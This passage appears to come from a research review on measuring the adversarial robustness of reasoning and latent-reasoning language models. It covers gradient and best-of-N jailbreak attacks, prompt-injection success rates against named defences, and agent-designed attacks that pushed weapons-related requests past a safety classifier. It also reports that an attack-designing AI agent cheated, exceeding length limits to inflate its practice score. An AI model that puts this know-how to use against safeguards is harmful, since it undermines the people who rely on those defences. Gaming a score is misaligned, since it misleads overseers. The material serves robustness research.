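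But the same attack may just get worse gradients when the reasoning is sampled text. Kim and colleagues expected GCG to be much less effective for the same compute if it targeted the answer of a model whose reasoning stayed intact. Whether this happened here depends on how the researchers computed gradients for Llama and DeepSeek, which they don't report. Their appendix gives code only for the latent models. The usual shortcuts for a text model are to score the answer directly after the question or after a stored chain of thought, and both leave out the prefix's effect on the chain.

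That omission could matter a great deal. In another test, the researchers swapped reasoning between clean and attacked questions, using Qwen3-0.6B, a small model whose written reasoning is easy to extract.

| Model | Clean question, clean reasoning | Clean question, attacked reasoning | Attacked question, attacked reasoning | Attacked question, clean reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B (text) | 70.67% | 35.33% | 32.33% | 70.33% |
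| CODI | 56.00% | 33.00% | 2.67% | 25.67% |
| CoLaR | 27.33% | 1.00% | 0.00% | 25.33% |
| RoT | 24.33% | 23.67% | 0.67% | 1.00% |

With its clean chain restored, Qwen3 answered attacked questions almost as well as clean ones. A clean chain usually leads to the right answer, and the model can copy that answer. So nearly all of the attack's effect on Qwen3 came through the chain, which a fixed-chain gradient omits. The attack still halved Qwen3's accuracy, perhaps because a prefix can disrupt a chain even if the search didn't select it to do so. For CoLaR, too, almost all of the effect came through the reasoning, but the attacker could compute that part of the gradient. By contrast, RoT's latents hardly affected its answers.

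Two of the 2018 warning signs of gradient obfuscation also appear in the results for the text models. A longer prefix gives an attacker more freedom and should lower accuracy further, but DeepSeek's accuracy on GSM8K was 61.44% with five-token prefixes and 60.67% with three-token prefixes. That difference is well within the variation between runs, and five tokens did work better than three against Llama.

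White-box attacks should also beat black-box ones. Llama kept 74% of its correct GSM8K answers under three-token GCG, and an average of 73% when given an irrelevant fact instead. An attacker who could try all 30 facts on each question would do at least as well as that average, without using gradients. The facts are longer than three tokens, so the two attacks weren't equally constrained. Still, theGCG search was probably poor if its optimised prefixes did no better than an average irrelevant sentence. The same search worked much better against CODI, which kept 14% of its correct answers with three-token prefixes.

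### Attacks without gradients

The results with irrelevant facts are the best evidence that part of the gap is real, because nobody used gradients to choose the facts. CODI kept fewer of its correct answers than Llama on all three maths benchmarks, by 9 points on GSM8K, 16 on SVAMP and 8 on MultiArith. The gap between CoLaR and DeepSeek was much larger, at 53, 41 and 38 points.

For CODI and Llama, though, the gap on GSM8K was 9 points with the facts and 55 points under GCG. The gap could be larger under GCG because the gradients on Llama are useless, or because GCG exploits a real weakness in CODI that fixed sentences trigger only by chance. A gradient-free search that adapted to each question would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers used the same 30 facts throughout.

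The comparison may also overstate Llama's robustness. It counts only questions that a model got right without an attack, and Llama got fewer right than CODI. If Llama got mostly the easier questions right, attacks would have been less likely to change its answers. This can't explain DeepSeek's advantage over CoLaR, because DeepSeek got far more questions right without an attack than CoLaR did.

### Latents that hardly matter

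A latent model is useful for this comparison only if its reasoning affects its answers. The three image models do not meet this condition. All three are built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the researchers compared them with that model reasoning in text. The attack ran 50 steps of PGD with pixel changes of up to 4/255. On V*, a benchmark of fine visual details, accuracy fell from 72.00% to 0.33% for the latent model LVR and from 42.00% to 8.67% for Qwen.

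LVR's accuracy on the original V* images was 72.00% whether it used its own latents, latents from attacked images, or zeros. The attack raised the score of a wrong answer at the question's last punctuation mark, just before latent reasoning began, so it didn't pass through the latents either. In effect, the test compared a model that answers directly with one that writes out its reasoning, much like the earlier experiments with rationales.

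Random pixel noise reversed the ranking. Qwen still answered 69% of the questions it had originally got right under all 50 random patterns, while LVR did so for 89%. Text reasoning therefore looked more robust than latent reasoning only when the attack used gradients. If Qwen sampled its reasoning chains, some of its failures may have come from random variation in sampling rather than from the noise.

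Latents can have just as little effect in text models. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to reason as Coconut does, then swapped latents between questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Accuracy for Llama 3 8B went from 60.9% to 61.0%. Swapping its written chains of thought instead cut accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%. The latents may have had so little effect on MMLU because the researchers had trained the models on logic puzzles.

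GSM8K is a better benchmark. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, cut latent reasoning short on three tasks. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answer with no latents, but on GSM8K they needed at least some of them. This supports using CODI's GSM8K result as the main test. Swapping in attacked latents also lowered CODI's accuracy on clean GSM8K questions from 56.00% to 33.00%, which supports the same choice.

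### Differences besides the gradient

The most obvious difference between the models is their training. In *CODI*, Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained their model on 385,000 maths problems whose solutions contained only equations. The Llama and DeepSeek models tested are general models with no such training. A model trained mostly on problems in which the numbers matter may learn to use every number it reads, whether it reasons in latents or in text. That would explain the CODI model's trouble with irrelevant facts and its weakness to numbers in GCG prefixes.

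Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B to write out its reasoning on the same problems, and it reached 61.6% on GSM8K, compared with 55.6% for CODI. The 2026 comparison used the general version of Llama instead. Attacking the fine-tuned version would show how much of the gap in that comparison comes from training.

Latent training can also fail without an attack. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *SIM-CoT* that Coconut's accuracy could fall to 12.5% when they raised the number of latents to five. The latents became nearly identical, and represented numbers but almost no operators such as plus or minus. To fix this, they trained each latent to encode a particular reasoning step. The resulting model, also called SIM-CoT, still kept only 2% of its correct answers under GCG, so better-organised latents are evidently not enough to make a model robust. But SIM-CoT has only 124 million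 parameters, and none of the text models in the comparison has more than about 2 billion.

The chains also differ in length. *Think Silently, Think Fast* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that a fine-tuned text model used 25.6 reasoning tokens per GSM8K problem, while the paper's CoLaR model used 5.6 latents at its strongest compression. With weaker compression, the same CoLaR model used 12.7 latents, and its accuracy rose from 26.8% to 40.1%. Attacking it at both settings would test whether longer reasoning improves robustness when the attacker has the full gradient.

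CoLaR could also help separate the effect of randomness from that of choosing tokens. It draws each latent as

hₖ = μₖ + σₖ · ε

where the model computes μₖ and σₖ, and ε is random noise whose distribution doesn't depend on the prompt. An attacker can therefore average exact gradients over draws of ε, as EOT does for image defences. CoLaR had the lowest accuracy of all under GCG, which suggests that randomness alone gives little protection. However, the published attack code is a general outline with no random draw, so CoLaR may not have been sampling during the test.

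Finally, the search tried at most 1,200 prefixes per question, while a standard GCG run tries 256,000. An exact gradient may lead an attacker to a harmful prefix within 30 steps when a noisy one would need thousands, so a short search is more likely to succeed against the model with the better gradient. The text models might look much less robust under a longer search.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

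A fair test would attack one text-reasoning model in three ways, with the same compute for each:

- a fixed-chain loss, with chains sampled once before the search
- the same loss with new chains at every step, averaged over several draws
- REINFORCE

The tester would evaluate every attack on newly sampled chains and answers. If generating new chains during the attack made it more successful, that would mean the stored chains were out of date. If REINFORCE improved it further, that would mean the usual gradient leaves out something important.

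The same model should also be able to reason in latents, to remove the difference in training. Dilgren and Wiegreffe have already trained models that can answer directly, in text or with latents. The small GPT-2 model they trained with CODI's method has the most closely matched text and latent modes, with accuracy on GSM8K only 3.5 points higher in text. If REINFORCE made the text mode fail about as often as the latent mode, poor gradients would explain most of the gap. If the text mode kept resisting the attack as the attack budget grew, sturdier reasoning would be the better explanation. REINFORCE could also fail because its gradient estimates are noisy, so the tester would have to check that sampling more chains per step no longer helped.

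This would take little compute because replies from these text models average about 30 tokens on GSM8K. Scoring 1,200 prefixes with 16 new replies each would take about 576,000 generated tokens per question, compared with 96 million if each reply were 5,000 tokens long. Testing the models with short replies would therefore be a sensible start, but it couldn't show how quickly the gradients get worse in chains as long as those of current reasoning models.

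Soft thinking can also make an ordinary text model differentiable, because the model feeds itself a weighted mixture of token embeddings instead of picking one token. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) reports that this works without fine-tuning and, with added Gumbel noise, can beat ordinary sampling on maths, coding and science tasks. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) runs each of its trained models with both sampled tokens and mixtures. An attacker could compute gradients through the mixtures and test the resulting prefixes on the sampled version. Any that worked would show that the sampled model had weaknesses its own gradients hid. Failure would show much less, because the mixtures may lead the model to reason differently.

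## Repeated sampling and search without gradients

The sampling that makes a reasoning model's gradients hard to estimate also gives an attacker a new chance every time the model answers. If an attack prompt works on a share p of the model's replies, the chance that it works at least once in n independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack with a 1% success rate per reply has a 9.6% chance of working within 10 tries, about 63% within 100 and 95% within 300.

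A lower success rate per reply therefore slows an attacker down without necessarily stopping the attack. If longer reasoning cuts p from 5% to 1%, the attacker needs 69 tries instead of 14 for an even chance of success. This gain in robustness matters a lot when failed tries can alert someone, but much less when the attacker can keep sending the same prompt.

The number of tries can also depend on who pays for the reasoning. Suppose p is 1% at every reasoning length, and the attacker has a budget for 100,000 generated tokens. Replies of 500 tokens allow 200 tries and an 87% chance of success, while replies of 5,000 tokens allow 20 tries and an 18% chance. Longer reasoning therefore looks much safer at equal compute, even though each reply is just as likely to go wrong. An attacker who plants instructions on a web page doesn't face this limit, because the victim pays for the tokens.

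### Easy targets and stubborn ones

The formula works only with the success rate for one particular attack on one particular target, not an average over many targets. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Gray Swan found a single strong prompt injection got past Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. Success rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance, those figures would be 38% and 99%, so some cases must be much easier to break than others.

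Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation. They give each harmful request its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution, which is a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests that survive N attempts then shrinks as a power of N when N is large:

share surviving ≈ C · N^(−α)

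The exponent α is small when many requests have a success rate close to zero. For Opus 4.5, the surviving share fell from 66.4% after 10 attempts to 37% after 100, which gives an α of about 0.25. If that trend continued, 1,000 attempts would break about 79% of cases. This is a rough extrapolation from two points, but Feng and colleagues tested the method by using 100 attempts per request to predict success at 1,000. Their average error was less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler estimate.

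The statistical model's predictions are pessimistic, though, because a Beta distribution never gives a request a success rate of exactly zero. It therefore predicts that every request will eventually succeed if it is repeated enough times. It can't distinguish a request that the language model always refuses from one that it would answer once in a million tries.

Rankings can also reverse as the number of attempts grows. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack using simple text changes did worse than a more sophisticated one on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. The same could happen with thinking budgets. Suppose that at a small budget half the prompts work 5% of the time and the others never work, while at a large budget every prompt works 1% of the time. The large budget looks safer after one try, when 1% of prompts succeed compared with 2.5% at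 the small budget, but less safe after 100 tries, when 63% have succeeded compared with 50%.

Results for newer models also leave it unclear how much attack success would rise with more attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the success rate within 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Opus 5's rate would rise to 74% within 1,000 attempts if all cases were equally vulnerable, but would stay at 2% if 2% of cases broke easily and the rest were unbreakable.

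VentureBeat reports that one attack on Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a coding environment. For a single scenario, 200 failures are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.5% per attempt. When Opus 4.6 controlled a graphical interface with extended thinking on, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and by the 200th attempt at least one had succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios.

### The Nag Factor

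Lucas and colleagues call the persistent attacker's advantage the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. Suppose a classifier adds random noise to every image and gives each attacked image the right label 80% of the time. If the developer chooses the noise once and reuses it, about 80% of the images get the right label on every try and the rest never do. With new noise on each try, an image has only an 11% chance of getting the right label ten times in a row. Both versions score 80% when each image is tested once.

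They checked this on randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. The randomised version was less robust to repeated tries than the fixed version, however many copies were used, even with the 100 that the defence's designers had used.

Greedy decoding is a language model's closest equivalent of fixed noise. It stops an attacker from getting a new reply by resending the same prompt, but changing a word may be enough to start a different reasoning chain. Beyer and colleagues found little difference between greedy decoding and sampling on a single try. Across their experiments, attacks succeeded on 16.4% of greedy replies and 14.1% of sampled ones, a gap that could be due to chance. With sampling, however, an attacker whose first try fails can resend the same prompt and may get a different reply.

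Lucas and colleagues advise anyone who designs a randomised defence to test a deterministic version alongside it, because randomness also weakens the black-box attacks that testers rely on.

A deterministic defence can be checked by brute force. One study took small regions around each image, with one to six dimensions, and compared PGD with a search that tried every point on a grid. On an undefended classifier, one run of PGD found 92% of the images that any of the study's methods could break, and 20 runs found all of them. On a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer, one run of PGD found 63% of the breakable images and 20 runs found 91%. The grid search found 95%, including some that PGD missed by following gradients.

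### Dividing the budget between searching and sampling

Beyer and colleagues consider the usual practice of sampling a single reply a poor use of a fixed compute budget, which the attacker could divide differently between optimising the prompt and sampling replies to it. They ran five attacks on their four non-reasoning models of up to 8 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark.

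One step of GCG against Llama 3.1 8B took about as much compute as sampling 92 replies of 256 tokens, so a 250-step attack uses as much as about 23,000 replies. Attackers who took fewer steps and sampled 100 to 200 replies could do as much harm as the usual attack with up to 100 times less compute. At equal compute, this approach raised the success rate by at most the 37 percentage points mentioned earlier.

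The table shows the share of requests on which GCG succeeded. The last column applies the formula for repeated tries to the one-reply figure, as if every request were equally vulnerable.

| Model | One reply | 50 replies | 50 replies if all requests were equally vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25% | 73% | Nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 65% | Nearly 100% |
| Llama 2 7B with "deep" safety training | 6% | 37% | 95% |
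| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 3% | 12% | 78% |

The model with circuit breakers refused most requests consistently, which is a more useful kind of robustness than refusing each request 97% of the time.

Gemma looked safer than Llama 3.1 with one reply per request but less safe with 50. Both gaps are small for a test with 100 requests, so this reversal alone isn't convincing. The results for GCG with the REINFORCE objective are clearer. The attack succeeded on 37% of requests for both models with one reply, but with 50 replies it succeeded on 84% for Gemma and 68% for Llama 3.1.

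More replies also give the automatic judge more chances to make a mistake. Two people checked 400 replies that the judge had labeled harmful, and agreed with it on 59% of those from the usual attacks and 54% of the borderline ones from repeated sampling. Correcting for this lowered the 50-reply figure for Gemma from 73% to 70%. The correction seems to assume that the judge's mistakes are independent across replies. If the judge repeats its mistakes across replies to the same request, the true figure could be much lower.

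### Prompts that barely improve

Beyer and colleagues also tested whether optimisation improved the prompts, by sampling replies to the prompt from every step of an attack and comparing them with replies to the first prompt. Only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR, which uses a language model to rewrite the prompt, consistently produced better prompts over time. The other attacks often did about as well with their starting prompt.

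Most replies fell into three groups: refusals, compliant replies that were incomplete or irrelevant, and harmful replies. GCG reduced the number of refusals, but in most cases the share of harmful replies among the non-refusals hardly changed. That would make sense for a loss that rewards an opening phrase of agreement. But the researchers can't explain why the REINFORCE version, which rewards harmfulness directly, produced the same pattern, even when the attack and the final test used the same judge.

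An attack that succeeds more often when it runs longer hasn't necessarily found better prompts. PAIR checks a reply at each of its 20 steps, so some of its success comes from having 20 tries. Even with no attack text, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 12% of the requests on one try and to 61% within 1,000 tries.

The best loss also depends on how many replies the attacker will sample. The researchers tried a loss that makes the first word of the reply as unpredictable as possible, without specifying any target text. After 250 steps of GCG against Llama 3.1 8B, attacks using this loss succeeded on 29% of requests with one reply and 84% with 50 replies, compared with 37% and 79% for the usual loss.

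It is uncertain how far these results apply to reasoning models, because a reply with a long chain of thought takes many more than 256 tokens. Scoring prompts through a long chain also takes more compute, so sampling could still be the better use of it.

### Four attacks built on one loop

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with attacks from four families. They describe all four as the same loop, in which the attacker proposes inputs, scores them, selects the most promising and uses them to update the next round.

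- Gradient attacks, here GCG, use gradients to propose token substitutions and the model's loss to score them.
- In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model writes an input, sees the target's response and a score, and tries again for five rounds. The researchers ran 32 such sessions per target and updated the attacking model's weights to favour what had worked.
- The search attack keeps a pool of past attempts and asks Gemini 2.5 Pro to write improved versions. A separate model scores each result from 1 to 10, because a plain pass or fail gives the search no sense of progress.
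- Human attackers do all of this by judgement. More than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The table gives the rates from the new automated attacks.

| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Search | Above 95% |
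| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | Gradient | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Retrains the model against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Search | 90% or more |
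| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Gives a detector model a secret test task | Reinforcement learning | Above 80% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | Search | 76% |

The attack success rate against MELON rose to 95% when the attacker knew how the defence worked. The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker substituted, and this accuracy was about the same as without the defence.

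People did even better than the search. At least one participant succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded on 69% with up to 800 queries per scenario. This comparison favours the humans, because many people worked independently on each scenario and the search had one run. The best participant among those who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75%.

Automated attackers can also learn to exploit the scoring method. Against StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker learned to repeat a phrase many times, which made the model likely to echo it. This earned a high score but gave no information about the defence. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out such cases.

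### What the attacks found about reasoning

None of the 12 defences relied on reasoning, so their failure doesn't show that longer reasoning fails too. The study does include some reasoning models as targets. Without any defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted all of the benchmark's fixed injections, but the search succeeded against it in 75% of scenarios. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed injections succeeded in 30% of scenarios and the search in 100%. Both models can reason before they answer, so reasoning alone can't account for GPT-5 Mini's advantage.

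The human contest included Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without a thinking budget of 16,000 tokens. The table shows the share of submitted attacks that succeeded when the model had no added defence.

| Scenario | Standard version | Thinking version |
|---|---|---|
| Slack, first task | 9.3% | 4.7% |
| Slack, second task | 28.8% | 10.7% |
| Workspace, first task | 2.7% | 5.0% |
| Workspace, second task | 4.4% | 5.3% |
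| Travel | 2.9% | 12.8% |

Thinking helped on both Slack tasks and hurt on the other three, so these rates show no consistent benefit from thinking. They are a poor measure of robustness, though, because participants differed in skill and many who had already succeeded kept submitting to try to win a prize for the shortest attack. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini also showed no clear trend between low and medium reasoning effort.

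In a different kind of search, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 was more likely to comply with harmful requests when extended thinking was off or set to low effort. It ran about 50 rounds of automated audits, each with 20 AI agents that looked for harmful behaviour and passed their findings to the next round. The agents used no gradients but could adapt to what earlier ones had found. Anthropic gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

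Black-box attacks tailored to reasoning models have reached reported success rates above 90%. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports rates of 94% to 100% on four commercial models.

### Why a black-box win means less for text

A black-box attack beating a white-box one on an image classifier is a warning sign of gradient obfuscation, because PGD usually makes good use of a working gradient. GCG does so much less dependably. Beyer and colleagues also ran AutoDAN, which evolves handwritten prompts without gradients. With one reply, AutoDAN succeeded on 71% of requests against Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 32% for GCG. Against Gemma, the rates were 61% and 25%. Neither model writes a long reasoning chain or has an added defence that might hide its gradients.

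GCG and AutoDAN search different inputs, because GCG changes only the tokens it appends, while AutoDAN can rewrite the text around the request. Gradient-free attacks sometimes have low success rates. For example, PAIR succeeded on 12% of requests against Llama 3.1.

The results for circuit breakers are harder to interpret. Ordinary GCG succeeded on 2% of requests in the REINFORCE study, while Nasr and colleagues reached 100% with reinforcement learning. The tests differed in other ways, but a gap that large on an image classifier would strongly suggest obfuscated gradients. Here it could also mean that GCG is just a weak attack.

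Published results for GCG vary widely, even on one model. In *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) collected success rates from five papers for Llama-2-7B on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests: 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%. They suspect that the randomness of the search is largely responsible. Differences in judging and settings probably contribute too. The 64-point gap between the highest and lowest rates is larger than the gains from longer reasoning that Wu and colleagues measured with fixed prompts. Running the same code at every thinking budget removes some of this variation, but it doesn't ensure that the attack is strong.

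### Better attacks from the same gradients

*Claudini* (2026) shows how much the standard attacks can be improved. The researchers gave an AI agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, the code and results of 33 published attacks on language models. The agent proposed a new algorithm to search for attack text, programmed it, tested it with a fixed amount of compute and used the result to design the next algorithm.

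One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open reasoning model that decides whether a message is safe. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful request, and the researchers then tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best published attack got 47.5% of these past the model. Attacks from two independent runs of the agent got 75% and 80% past it.

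These attacks avoided the problem of following a gradient through a long chain of reasoning. Their target text made the model skip its reasoning and immediately call the message safe, so the loss didn't have to account for a sampled chain. The result therefore can't show how well GPT-OSS-Safeguard would resist an attack that let it reason. The improvement came from searching better with the same kind of gradient.

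In another experiment, the agent developed an attack by trying to make three older models output random strings of tokens. The researchers then used this attack on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. Although the agent had never worked on that model or on prompt injection, its attack made the model output a chosen word in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best published attack after automatic tuning.

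Most of the progress came from combining and tuning existing methods, with few new ideas. An agent that started with only GCG and internet access did much worse. Some agents also cheated. Late in one run, the agent began lengthening the attack text beyond the limit and trying many random seeds, which improved its practice score but didn't help on new requests.

If an agent can raise attack success from 47.5% to 80% without any change to the target, then a failed attack with an off-the-shelf optimiser is weak evidence of either robustness or obfuscation. A black-box win can still be informative when a tester compares the same model with and without reasoning. If a black-box search beats GCG by 40 points in both modes, GCG is probably the weaker attack, and the gap isn't evidence about the reasoning chain. If the lead grows from 10 points without reasoning to 60 with it, the chain is probably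 interfering with the gradient attack in a way that it doesn't interfere with the search.

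## How to test whether a reasoning gain is real

A model shows a reasoning gain when attacks succeed less often as its thinking budget grows. Either a weak attack or a robust model can produce a low success rate, so testers have to examine the attack as closely as the model to tell whether the gain is real.

The right checks depend on whether the attack used the model's gradients. Wu and colleagues measured their gains with fixed prompts, so a tester checking those gains could skip the gradient checks and look for better prompts. For OpenAI's soft-token attack on o1, a tester would need to do both.

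### The five warning signs in text

Athalye and colleagues wrote their list of warning signs for image classifiers. Testers can run similar comparisons on reasoning models, but each comparison gives weaker evidence than it does for image classifiers.

| Sign in image classifiers | What to run on a reasoning model | Suspicious result | Why it can mislead for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat iterative ones | GCG for one step and for hundreds, with the final prompts tested on new chains | The long search does no better | Many attacks barely improve their starting prompt, even on ordinary models |
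| Black-box attacks beat white-box ones | GCG and a gradient-free search at equal cost, with and without reasoning | The search's lead grows when the model reasons | Gradient-free searches often beat GCG on ordinary models too |
| Unlimited attacks fail on some inputs | An attack that can rewrite all the text the attacker controls | Success stays well below 100% | Perhaps no text would make the model comply |
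| Random sampling succeeds where gradients fail | As many random token strings as the attack tried | Random strings work as well as optimised ones | Every try also draws a new chain, which may be the real cause |
| More freedom does not raise success | A longer suffix or more soft tokens | Success stays flat | A longer suffix takes longer to search |

The unlimited attack is the test that carries over least well from image classifiers to language models. An attacker who can replace a whole image is certain to succeed, but a language model might refuse to help build a weapon however the attacker words the request. Failure of an unlimited attack is a more useful sign when the attacker wants something harmless, such as the answer 42, which some prompt will almost certainly produce.

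Resending the unchanged prompt is a simple control for the random-string test. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* tested prefixes of random tokens and prefixes of irrelevant facts, and the accuracy of its two text-reasoning models fell similarly with both. If those models sampled their chains of thought, some of the errors might have occurred without a prefix.

The same paper shows that a flat result is hard to interpret. On SVAMP, as on GSM8K, five-token prefixes worked no better than three-token ones against the DeepSeek model (65.0% accuracy with five tokens and 64.3% with three). On MultiArith, they worked slightly better (95.0% and 97.3%). Obfuscated gradients or a search too short to make use of two extra tokens could explain these mixed results.

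A clean result on all five signs isn't proof of sound gradients either, as Popovic and colleagues showed with a noise-based defence.

### Finding faults in the attack

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes six indicators that testers can measure from an attack to find faults in it. Testers check the gradient and its stability on a few images before the full attack, and most of the other indicators afterwards. Each time an indicator reveals a fault, they fix the fault and repeat the attack.

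| Indicator | What it detects in an image attack | A similar check for a reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Confirm that the loss includes the prompt's effect on the chain |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the image move the loss by 10% or more on average | Score one prompt after several new chains, and compare the spread with the differences between candidate prompts |
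| Silent success | The attack finds a working image but returns a later one that fails | Keep the best prompts from the whole search and retest them on new chains |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss fell by at least 1% of its total range in the last ten steps | Do the same with the loss averaged over many chains |
| Transfer failure | The image fools the simplified model used in the attack, but not the real one | Compare the target answer's probability after stored chains and after new ones |
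| Unlimited attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on changes | Let the attack rewrite all the text the attacker controls |

The gradient check needs the most care with sampled text, because software returns a normal-looking gradient even when the part that runs through the reasoning chain is missing. A test for zeros or errors would not detect this.

When an attack's loss is computed on a fixed reasoning chain, the most useful indicator is probably whether the attack transfers to new chains. If the target answer has a probability of 90% after the stored chain but 5% after new ones, the attack has overfit to the stored chain, and more steps on that chain are unlikely to help.

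Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to seven flawed evaluations of image defences, using 100 images for each. Fixing the faults lowered accuracy under attack from 32–95% to 0–9%. For one defence, raising the attack steps from 10 to 100 was enough to cut accuracy from 48% to 0%. An adversarially trained classifier that kept 48% accuracy triggered none of the indicators.

They also found silent success in the attack code of four popular software libraries. Against the defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer, the original attack had found and then discarded working images for 23% of the test set. The repaired attack lowered accuracy from 67% to 9%. Two indicators still signalled problems, correctly, as Tramèr and colleagues had already broken the same kind of defence almost completely.

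### Fixed chains and new chains

Once the attack has no obvious faults, the tester can change one thing at a time and check whether the gain remains. In every comparison, the tester should evaluate the attack's final prompts on newly sampled reasoning chains.

The fixed-chain loss is a natural starting point. The tester compares attacks that use stored chains, new chains at every step, or REINFORCE, with the same number of steps and chains for each. REINFORCE might help even if new chains don't, because it includes the prompt's effect on which chains the model writes.

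Swapping chains between clean and attacked inputs gives a rough idea of how much a fixed-chain loss could miss. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B attacked images along with the chains it had written for the clean versions. On MMStar, a set of visual questions, this raised accuracy from 18% to 52%, compared with 56% on clean images. On V*, it raised accuracy from 8% to 25%, compared with 42% on clean images. So most of the attack's effect on MMStar, and about half on V*, came through the chain. These shares may be somewhat too high, because a clean chain often contains the right answer.

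### Sampling with and without randomness

With greedy decoding or a fixed random seed, a model produces the same reasoning chain each time the tester sends the same prompt. Croce and colleagues also fixed the seed of some image defences to remove their randomness. If an attack works much better without the randomness, the randomness was hindering it.

Removing randomness doesn't make a language model differentiable. A fixed seed keeps the sampler's random numbers the same, and greedy decoding doesn't use any, but the model still has to pick one token at every step. As the input changes gradually, its output therefore still stays flat in some places and jumps in others. An image defence with fixed noise, by contrast, often has an ordinary gradient. If an attack on a language model still fails without randomness, then randomness wasn't the only obstacle, and useless gradients may be another.

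For reasoning models, a fixed seed is usually better than greedy decoding, which can make them repeat themselves endlessly and so keep the test from measuring the behavior it was meant to measure.

Success on a fixed seed can also be luck. Suppose every prompt produces the bad answer on 1% of reasoning chains. An attacker who tries 300 prompts with one seed has about a 95% chance of finding one that succeeds, but that prompt will still work on only 1% of new seeds. If it instead works on 40% of new seeds, the model was already vulnerable and the randomness only made the attack harder to find.

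### Moving prompts from short budgets to long ones

The tester can also optimise prompts at a short thinking budget, or with reasoning off, and then test them at a long one. This avoids following a gradient through the long chain of reasoning. If the transferred prompts succeed more often than prompts optimised directly at the long budget, the direct attack missed weaknesses.

A low transfer rate is much harder to interpret, since a prompt designed for a model that answers immediately may not suit one that reasons at length. Croce and colleagues found a similar problem with a purification defence that takes 20 steps. The classifier alone was 63.0% accurate under attack. Adding the defence looked like a small gain, with 65.9% accuracy on images designed for the classifier alone, but accuracy fell to 61.1% on images designed for a five-step version of the defence. A tester of reasoning models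 should likewise transfer prompts designed at several reasoning budgets, including some close to the long budget being tested.

The way a tester chooses prompts can make robustness appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose every adversarial prompt works on 20% of reasoning chains, whether the reasoning budget is short or long. If the tester tries each prompt once at the short budget, keeps the ones that worked, and tries those once at the long budget, success seems to fall from 100% to 20%. Retesting the chosen prompts on new chains at both budgets removes this error.

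### Gradients and search at equal cost

Comparing GCG with a gradient-free search shows whether the gradient helps, if both attacks get the same compute. Beyer and colleagues measure compute in arithmetic operations. They count about two per model parameter for each token the model processes or generates, and four more per parameter for each token in a backward pass. By this measure, one step of GCG used as much compute as sampling 92 replies of 256 tokens, compared with 322 replies for AutoDAN and 35 for PAIR.

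Long chains change how many replies match one GCG step in computation. Suppose GCG scores 512 candidates using a stored chain of 5,000 tokens. The model has to process the whole chain again for each candidate, and computing the gradient takes about as many operations as three more passes. One step therefore takes about as many operations as generating 515 complete replies, so a search without gradients should be allowed 515 replies per GCG step. The tester should also report running time, because a GPU processes existing text much faster than it generates new text.

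Gradient attacks on text are often weak even without obfuscation. If a gradient-free search succeeds more often than a gradient attack, that points to obfuscation only if the gap is larger when the model reasons than when it doesn't.

### Planting a weakness

All these comparisons can mislead if all the attacks are weak. To check for this, the tester runs the same attacks on a model with a known weakness, as a positive control. If an attack can't find that weakness, its failure on the real target isn't evidence that the target is robust.

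Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, built such a control for image classifiers. For each test image, it works as follows:

1. Sample random points well inside the range of permitted changes, and others on its edge.
2. Keep every layer of the classifier except the last, and train a new last layer to separate the inner points from the edge points.
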